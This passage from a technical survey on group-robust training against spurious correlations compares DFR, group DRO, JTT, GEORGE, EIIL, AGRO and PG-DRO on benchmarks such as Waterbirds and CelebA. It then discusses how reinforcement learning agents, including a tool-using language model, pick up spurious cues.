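With validation data, DFR roughly matches group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is 3.0 points behind. It needs group labels only for the validation set and has one setting to tune, the penalty strength. It also works with a poor starting model. Retraining raised one Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

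The comparison isn't quite even, however, because DFR learns from the validation examples, while group DRO uses them only for tuning. This matters on Waterbirds because the validation set is balanced. DFR retrained on about 500 validation images, roughly 125 per group, while the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. When DFR used training data instead, it scored below group DRO on all four datasets, by almost 12 points on CivilComments.

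Memorisation is a likely reason for this drop. A network that has memorised its few conflicting examples already classifies them correctly, so they are little help in identifying which features will work on new ones. In support of this explanation, leaving those examples out of the initial training raised DFR's score on CelebA from 80.7% to 89.0%, even though the network learned its features from less data.

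DFR also depends on good features. Without pretraining on ImageNet, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 53.9%, because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, with 162,770 images, it fell only from 88.3% to 85.0%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

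### A benchmark of 20 methods

Four benchmarks are a narrow basis for ranking methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods, including ERM, group DRO and DFR, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. They distinguish four ways in which groups can differ between training and testing:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in testing.
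- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attribute values appear only in testing.

Existing methods improved robustness to some of these shifts but not others, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

This classification helps to explain the earlier results. Yang and colleagues found a spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, along with other shifts, but listed MultiNLI only under attribute imbalance. So MultiNLI, where group DRO most clearly beats balanced data, is by their measure not mainly a test of spurious correlation. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' view that the negation cue is too mild to dominate training.

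Yang and colleagues also report that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, such as worst-case precision. Precision is the share of examples given a label that actually have it. Suppose a CelebA model is right on 88% of blond men and 88% of other men. With the group sizes of the training set, it correctly labels about 1,220 men as blond and wrongly labels about 8,000 as blond, so the label's precision among men is only 13%. A model with equal accuracy across groups can therefore produce many false alarms for a rare label, which may be unacceptable in a medical test.

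Selecting the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well, and it requires no group labels.

### Repairing a biased model with little data

In most of these experiments, the validation data contained enough examples of the rare groups to guide tuning. Delzer and Bender studied a harder situation in 2026, with few images, a very strong cue and almost no conflicting cases for validation. They used five image tasks:

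- **Squares:** tell a dark square from a bright one, with background brightness as the cue.
- **Smiling:** recognise smiling faces in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17:** detect breast cancer metastases in tissue images, with a colour cast that differs between two hospitals as the cue.
- **Follicles:** tell growing ovarian follicles from immature ones, with their size as the cue.

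For each of the first four tasks, Delzer and Bender made two datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue agrees with the label in 98% of the images, and each of the two conflicting groups makes up 1%. In the asymmetric version, the cue is evenly split in one class but has the same value in 98% of the other, so there is only one rare group, with 1% of all images. Each rare group therefore has 8 training images and 2 validation images. The correlation in Follicles occurs naturally, and the dataset has 1,507 images, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

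On each dataset, every method started from the same biased model, a ResNet-18 (a small image network) trained by ERM. Group DRO updated all the model's layers, with a weight decay of 0.1. DFR retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data. This subset contained only 32 images on every dataset except Follicles.

The other three methods came from research on explaining model decisions. P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, and removes it from every example. RR-ClArC trains the model further with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the model's prediction and asks a teacher whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label.

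Each cell in the table gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by the worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All methods except CFKD used the correct group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
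| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
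| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, from a mean of 22% to 48%, while DFR reached 36%. RR-ClArC and CFKD had higher means, of about 61% and 63%. Group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD did worse than the uncorrected model. Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8% on symmetric Smiling and raised it by less than three percentage points on both Blond datasets.

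CFKD led partly because it had extra information. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on a version of the data without the spurious correlation. The other methods had nothing comparable, although they did receive group labels, which CFKD doesn't need.

The design also differs greatly from the original use of group DRO, which trains with the worst-group objective from the start. Here, the uncorrected model already classified every training image correctly on seven of the nine datasets. Its losses were often so small that group DRO had little to correct, and the maximum validation score typically came only after several hundred passes. Delzer and Bender name this as a likely handicap. Their networks also started from random weights, while Sagawa and colleagues used pretrained ones.

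The same conditions put DFR at a disadvantage. In most cases, the model already had perfect accuracy on the 32 images that DFR used for retraining. On Follicles, the model classified only 81.6% of these images correctly, and there DFR had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods. To keep the images the same for all methods, Delzer and Bender gave DFR no held-out data, and they acknowledge that this probably reduced its effectiveness.

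Model selection added noise because a rare group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender also chose models by average group accuracy, not directly by worst-group accuracy. The noise affected group DRO less than RR-ClArC, probably because group DRO had fewer settings to tune and so fewer chances to fit those two images by luck.

The results are therefore evidence about repairing a finished model with very little data. The study did not test how group DRO would have done on the same 800 images if it had replaced ERM from the first step.

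## Training when group labels are missing or wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and developers usually rely on group labels in the validation data as well. The training labels take more work to collect, since CelebA, for example, has 162,770 training images and 19,867 validation images. In a dataset of online comments, annotators would have to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Labelling only the validation data takes less work, but the developer still has to know which attribute to label.

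### Approximate labels

Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact the training labels have to be. They trained on CelebA with the strong $L_2$ penalty but replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick. They also added four distractors: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. These five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours give $2^6 = 64$ groups.

With the approximate labels, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. It kept about 84% of the gain over ERM. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender, so most blond men were still in different groups from most blond women. A grouping that mixes matching and conflicting cases more evenly would be a harder test.

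### Groupings that hide the cue

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, constructed groupings on which group DRO fails. In their example, the cue and the label are each either 0 or 1. The following counts fit this example, with 200 training cases in each group.

| Cue | Label | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
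| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

The cue agrees with the label in 150 of the 200 cases in each group, so a rule that copies the cue has an error rate of 25% in both groups and in every mixture of them. If the adversary raises the weight of group 2, it adds conflicting cases with cue 1 and label 0, but it also adds twice as many matching cases with cue 0 and label 0. With weight $q$ on group 1, the cue's influence on the label is

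$$P(y=1 \mid \text{cue}=1) - P(y=1 \mid \text{cue}=0) = \frac{1+q}{2} - \frac{q}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

No choice of $q$ changes this difference, so the adversary cannot break the correlation.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), which also lets the adversary change the weights of examples within a group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $N$ training examples and a training share of $p_g$, the adversary must respect

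$$q_g \le \frac{p_g}{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{N} \le q(x,y \mid g) \le \frac{1}{\beta n_g}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings between 0 and 1. Within each group, the examples with the highest losses get the maximum weight and the rest get the minimum. The lower limit means that a smaller share of a large group gets the maximum weight. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share is about 11% for a group that makes up half the data and 18% for one that makes up a tenth. To save time and keep training stable, the algorithm changes these weights only about once per pass through the data.

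To test GC-DRO on CelebA, Zhou and colleagues made two groups like those in the table. In one, all the men had dark hair and the women were evenly split between blond and dark; in the other, all the women had dark hair and the men were evenly split. They made similar conflicting groups for MultiNLI. For a dataset of tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, they grouped the tweets only by the author's predicted dialect. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the correct groups, averaged over five runs. The group DRO results use Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm.

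| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | GC-DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With the imperfect groups, group DRO did barely better than ERM. GC-DRO recovered most of the lost worst-group accuracy on CelebA, although its average accuracy there was 89.3%, against 95.9% for ERM. When Zhou and colleagues instead sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning, worst-group accuracy was 32.8% for group DRO and 45.1% for GC-DRO. They chose all these models using correctly labelled validation groups, so the experiments tested the effect of wrong labels only in training.

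### Upweighting a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, did without training groups altogether. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Repeat these examples in the training set, for example 50 times each.
4. Train a new model by ERM on the enlarged set.

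Training of the first model has to stop early, when the model tends to rely on the cue and its errors therefore include many conflicting cases. If training continues until the model fits every example, it makes no errors on the training set, so there is nothing to upweight.

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss on a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the highest current losses. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

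| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy fell most on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

In Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the errors but is only 1.2% of the training data. More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Upweighting them still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without it. Replacing every error with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group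 accuracy only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing the proportions of the groups, as reweighting does, rather than by finding particular images.

Keeping the upweighted set fixed also matters. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 10 passes and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. CVaR DRO recomputes its set at every step, and on Waterbirds it switched between upweighting the worst group and upweighting other groups.

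### Clustering features

Groups can also come from the internal features of a trained network. If two kinds of example within a class had identical features, the network would have to treat them alike, and its accuracy on them would be the same. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the features separate them at least partly. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, used this idea in a method called GEORGE:

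1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Take each example's features from the layer before the output and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits them further to catch small ones.
4. Train a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. GEORGE's result there was weak because its clusters were poor. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of the examples in that cluster were blond men.

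When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a large pretrained image network, 93% of the images in one cluster were of blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But the original features worked better than BiT's on the other datasets, and the researchers had no automatic way to choose between them. SpRAy, which appears in Delzer and Bender's 2026 study, looks for groups in explanation maps instead.

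Clusters can reveal a problem even when retraining does not fix it. In a skin cancer dataset, 48% of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The ERM model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks malignant images above benign ones and is at most 1, was 0.957 overall. It was 0.922 without the patched images and 0.875 when the only benign images included were those that had needed a biopsy. Without using biopsy labels, GEORGE found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy in 70% of runs. Neither GEORGE's retraining nor group DRO with the true groups changed the 0.875 much, which suggests that these cases are simply hard to classify.

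### Inferring environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, divided the data by how the label relates to a first model's predictions. Their method, EIIL, works as follows:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments.
3. Adjust these probabilities so that the reference model's scores relate to the label as differently as possible in the two environments.
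4. Train a new model with the two environments as groups, using group DRO or another method that takes environment labels.

EIIL measures the difference in step 3 by multiplying the model's scores by a number $w$ and computing how fast the loss in each environment changes at $w = 1$. If the reference model relies on the background, larger scores lower the loss on matching images and raise it on conflicting ones. Creager and colleagues proved that separating matching from conflicting images makes the difference as large as possible if the reference model uses only the cue.

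On Waterbirds, EIIL put most of the conflicting images in one environment, and combining it with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups. On CivilComments, a larger dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% using the true groups. The CivilComments experiment used a faster version of EIIL that separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions.

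EIIL depends on the reference model having learned the cue. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by varying the share of wrong labels. In the standard version, 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 85% of the time in training. ERM learned the colour and scored 13.8% on test data where colour usually pointed to the wrong label. EIIL scored 68.4%, close to the 75% limit set by the wrong labels. But when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, ERM learned the shape and did well, and EIIL failed. With a reference model built to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level, which confirms that the original reference model caused the failure.

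### Searching for the worst groups

JTT, GEORGE and EIIL all fix their groups before the final training. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, let an adversary revise the groups as training proceeds:

1. Train ERM models on parts of the data and record their predictions on the examples they did not see. This gives realistic errors even for networks that would fit all their training data.
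2. Feed these predictions, the correct label and the example's features to a small *grouper* network, which gives each example a probability of belonging to each group.
3. Train the main model to lower the loss of the worst groups.
4. Train the grouper to raise that loss by reassigning examples, then return to step 3.

AGRO starts its grouper from clusters based on the features and errors of ERM models. With a random start, the grouper can put every example in the same group, which makes the method equivalent to ERM.

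The next table gives accuracy on one known conflicting group per dataset. For CivilComments, that group is toxic comments that mention Black people. Group DRO used group labels in both training and validation, and the other methods used none. Paranjape and colleagues used the class labels as EIIL's groups on every dataset here except Waterbirds, as in the original EIIL experiments on large datasets.

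| Dataset | ERM | JTT | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 75.8% | 71.9% | 54.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| CelebA | 39.6% | 75.8% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 69.2% | 86.8% |
| CivilComments | 58.3% | 40.7% | 52.8% | 88.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% |

AGRO was the only method without group labels that outperformed ERM on all four datasets, but it scored well below group DRO on CelebA. EIIL scored highly on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare, because it balanced the classes.

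Word overlap is a second cue in MultiNLI, because sentence pairs that share many words are often entailments. Group DRO, trained with groups based only on negation words, scored 43.1% on the known worst group for this cue, compared with 45.5% for ERM and 51.8% for AGRO.

Paranjape and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what members of AGRO's groups had in common. Annotators saw four members of a group and chose which of two candidates belonged with them. They were right 70.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The groups contained possible cues outside the known set, such as antonyms in contradictions and words like "only" in neutral pairs. A person still has to decide whether such a pattern is spurious.

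### Predicting groups from a few labels

If the developer knows which attribute is spurious, it may be enough to label that attribute in a small sample. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, trained a classifier on such a sample to predict the attribute, then applied it to the whole training set. Their method, PG-DRO, keeps the predicted probabilities instead of assigning each example to one group. If the classifier gives an image of a landbird a 60% chance of showing water and a 40% chance of showing land, 60% of the image's loss counts towards landbirds on water and 40% towards landbirds on land.

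If $p_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, PG-DRO minimises

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ig}$$

The second term is the group adjustment from Sagawa and colleagues, with the expected group size in place of the count. If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula becomes group DRO with that adjustment.

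PG-DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with group labels on the validation set only. Group DRO, which also used labels on the training set, scored 90.7% and 88.7%. These differences are within the variation between runs, so PG-DRO's main benefit is that it needs fewer group labels. When Ghosal and Li used labels on only 5% of the validation set, about 60 images for Waterbirds and 988 for CelebA, PG-DRO still reached 89.2% and 89.4%. SSA, an earlier method that also predicts groups from a small labelled sample, reached 87.1% and 86.7%.

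PG-DRO needs fewer labels than group DRO but the same knowledge of the cue.

### Errors that have nothing to do with the cue

Methods that search for groups through a model's errors or high losses can also pick out examples that are mislabelled or hard. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images with two possible labels, where 1% of the images conflict with the cue and 5% of the labels are wrong. If the first model copies the cue, its errors include 95 correctly labelled conflicting images and 495 mislabelled matching images. Mislabelled images then make up 84% of the errors, so upweighting the errors mostly teaches the second model wrong labels.

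Real error sets can be just as diluted. In MultiNLI, JTT's first model misclassified roughly 60,000 training pairs, and only 2.2% of them came from the group on which ERM did worst. Paranjape and colleagues suspect that GEORGE did poorly on the same dataset because it overfitted to groups with wrong labels. AGRO is also vulnerable to wrong labels, because its grouper receives the same kind of error for a mislabelled example as for a conflicting one.

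*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes two ways the first stage can fail. In JTT, the first model may overfit the training data, and in EIIL, wrongly inferred groups may prevent the second model from learning stable features. Training on hard examples can still be useful for other purposes. Panaganti and colleagues deliberately group a language model's training prompts by difficulty, but such groups do not target a spurious cue.

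### Choosing a model without group labels

Most of these methods still use labelled validation groups to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are worse than those of ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy. But a small labelled set can be enough. JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

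GEORGE instead keeps the model with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster. This gave the 76.2% on Waterbirds reported above, while choosing by the true groups gave 83.8%. Both figures come from validation data weighted to match the skew of the training set. Without that weighting, the rare groups counted for more and choosing by clusters gave 83.3%, but this result relies on Waterbirds having a balanced validation set.

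AGRO chooses models by their accuracy on the worst groups it has discovered. On MultiNLI, this gave 82.3%, the same as choosing by the known groups. Choosing by the known groups raised GEORGE's score on MultiNLI from 54.3% to 76.0%, so model choice caused much of its poor result. Yang and colleagues' worst-class rule is a simpler alternative.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, went the other way and made fuller use of the validation labels. They extended PG-DRO so that its group predictor no longer has to recognise the attribute accurately. Its task is to produce soft groups that lead to a good final model. Leaving out the penalties on large weights, the method solves two nested problems:

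$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi,\,\eta} \; \max_g L_g^{\text{val}}(W^*;\theta) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{tr}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\phi)$$

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \max_q \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g^{\text{soft}}(W;\theta,\phi) - \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{g=1}^{m} \Big(q_g - \frac{1}{m}\Big)^2 \Big\}$$

The inner problem trains the last layer $W$ on examples without group labels, using soft group assignments from a predictor with parameters $\phi$. The outer problem adjusts the predictor, the rest of the network $\theta$ and the setting $\eta$ to lower the worst-group loss on group-labelled validation data. A larger $\eta$ keeps the group weights closer to equal. The KL term keeps the predicted group shares $\pi_\phi$ close to the shares $\pi_{\text{tr}}$ in a small group-labelled sample.

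This replaces a search that trains a separate model for each value of $\eta$. Shen and colleagues report significantly better worst-group predictions, with or without group labels on the training set, in tests where the group shares and the content of the minority groups changed together. But the network now learns directly from the validation labels, so measuring its worst-group accuracy fairly requires another labelled set.

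## How reinforcement learning agents learn spurious cues

An image classifier that relies on the background produces wrong labels, which anyone with the correct labels can count. An agent takes several actions before it finishes a task, so a spurious cue can change one of them without changing the outcome. For example, a language model that searches the web because of a tag in the prompt may still answer correctly without using the results. The agent's own choices can also create correlations that did not exist when training began.

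### Correlations that the agent creates

Researchers first described *causal confusion* in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. A causally confused model relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a brake indicator on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a model that sees the dashboard can match the recordings by braking only when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so a model that had learned this rule would never brake.

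A reinforcement learning agent can learn spurious cues even though it tries out actions and observes the consequences. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, explains that an agent can learn what an action leads to without learning which features of the situation are responsible. If all the items that users click on have clickbait headlines, a recommendation agent may learn to choose items by their headlines.

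In that case the correlation comes from the environment. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) showed that the agent's policy can also create a spurious correlation, an effect called *policy confounding*. In the paper's example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the entrance to a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember the signal, and it always knows its location. Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, its location on the path is enough to indicate the right goal, so the agent can ignore the remembered signal.

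Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, then tested them with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents' returns dropped because they could no longer choose the correct goal after leaving their usual path.

Location is the spurious attribute here, and each combination of signal and path can count as a group. While the agent still moves at random, each signal occurs with both paths about equally often. As the agent settles on its routes, the groups that conflict with those routes shrink towards zero, so the agent's own behaviour biases its data.

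Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's actions are especially exposed to this. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common ingredient of such algorithms, the *advantage*, reduces the problem. Training can weight each action by its expected return $Q$, or by the advantage $A$, which subtracts the average return $V$ over all the situations that the agent treats as the same. If $p$ is the share of one state and action among these situations, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return of the rest, then

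$$A = Q - V = (1-p)\,(Q - \tilde{Q})$$

For example, an agent in a corridor might earn a reward for reaching a door only if it has already picked up a key. If the agent attends only to its location and reaches the door with the key 95% of the time, its return is 1 with the key and 0 without it, for an average of 0.95. The advantage is then 0.05 with the key and −0.95 without it. A failure therefore has 19 times the weight of a success, whereas under $Q$ its weight would be zero.

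In Suau's experiments in three simple environments, agents trained with $Q$ failed when they were off their usual paths, while agents trained with the advantage still performed well. The advantage does not fully protect against this failure, since PPO normally uses it and the agents in the icy maze still failed. It also cannot amplify a failure that never occurs, so an agent that always arrives with the key gets no correction.

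To avoid learning a spurious correlation, an agent has to keep visiting situations where the correlation doesn't hold. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that many algorithms, including some with formal guarantees about how much experience they need, learn spurious correlations if they explore too little. To address this, the paper proposed an exploration strategy in which the agent tests possible causes by acting on them.

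### Groups defined over decisions

*Spurious Tool Use* defines what a shortcut is in an intermediate decision, the choice of tool. Let $x_c$ be the content of a question, $a$ a cue in the prompt and $R = 1$ a correct final answer. A policy $\pi$ has a spurious correlation between the cue and a tool $T_s$ if

$$\pi(T_s \mid x_c, a) \gg \pi(T_s \mid x_c) \quad\text{and}\quad P(R=1 \mid x_c, T_s) \le P(R=1 \mid x_c, T \ne T_s)$$

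Under this definition, the cue makes the agent much more likely to use the tool, but using the tool does not improve the agent's chance of answering correctly. The definition includes harmless tool use, such as a search whose results the agent ignores.

The groups are then combinations of the kind of question, which determines the useful tool, and the presence of the cue. In the main experiments, which attached a cue to every question of one kind, the training data for a cue on factual questions looked like this:

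| Question | Useful tool | Cue | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Web search | Present | 500 |
| Factual | Web search | Absent | 0 |
| Mathematical | Python interpreter | Present | 0 |
| Mathematical | Python interpreter | Absent | 500 |

The most important conflicting group is mathematical questions with the cue. To measure the shortcut, the researchers gave the agent each test question with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. Both versions contain the same question, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result.

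In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) used a related test on simpler agents. They changed one feature of a situation, such as whether a heart-attack patient also has arm pain, and checked whether the policy still worked. A policy can fail this test because the change made the task harder, so they compared the policy with others that had learned from fewer features. They suspected a spurious correlation only if one of those did much better.

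### Needless searches on mathematical questions

*Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, as its agent. The training algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt. The agent trained on factual questions from Natural Questions and mathematical problems from DeepMath. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

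Each run used a different cue. Three cues had some association with searching, and the researchers attached them to the factual questions:

- a line giving a web index as the question's source;
- a tag with the word "reference";
- an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents.

The table shows how these agents did on mathematical test questions from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of easier problems not used in training.

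| Cue in training | Test set | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
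| | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

The answer-tag cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 percentage points, and the web-index cue raised it on GSM8K by 39.2. In agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time changed the search rate by less than 2 points.

The drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how often the agent takes the shortcut. With the web-index cue, the agent searched on two fifths of the GSM8K questions, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the cue. The answer tags caused fewer searches on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. On DeepMath, part of the drop comes from the instruction itself, since it also lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

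Needless tool calls can make models less accurate, though. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested a range of language models on GSM8K problems that each model could usually solve without tools. Giving the models a Python interpreter lowered their accuracy on these problems by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points, depending on the type of model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the calls add text to the context without adding useful information.

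### Why the shortcut formed for only one tool

The researchers also tried attaching three programming cues to the mathematical questions: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script and a tag with the word "code". The cues had little effect on needless Python calls for factual questions, which should have increased if imbalance in the data were enough to produce a shortcut. The largest increase was 5.2 points, for the script line, which also produced increases of 3.4 points in the untrained model and 4.1 in a model trained without cues.

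*Spurious Tool Use* attributes the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematical ones. The programming cues might instead have been weaker. To test which explanation was right, the researchers put the programming cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematical ones. The next table gives the range of changes in needless tool calls, in percentage points, across three cues and two test sets.

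| Type of cue | On factual questions (learned) | On mathematical questions (barely learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Searches: +7.7 to +39.2 | Python calls: −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Programming | Searches: 0.0 to +3.5 | Python calls: −0.3 to +5.2 |

Only the search cues on factual questions had a large effect, so the shortcut seems to need both a task that the agent is learning to solve and a cue whose meaning fits the tool. The task would matter because reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earn more reward than the alternatives. If Python calls rarely lead to extra correct answers, training won't consistently strengthen them, with or without a cue. The cue's meaning may matter because the pretrained model already has some connection between the cue and the tool, which training can strengthen.

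The evidence for the role of competence is still limited, because it comes from comparing web search, which the agent learned to use, with Python, which it did not. The two tools differ in other ways too. A more direct test would be to continue training until the agent improved at mathematics, then check whether the programming cues started to trigger Python calls.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. In the following runs, which all used the answer-tag cue, the researchers varied what share of the questions with the cue were factual. The rest of these questions belonged to the conflicting group.

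| Share of questions with the cue that were factual | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in searches on DeepMath (points) | 21.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
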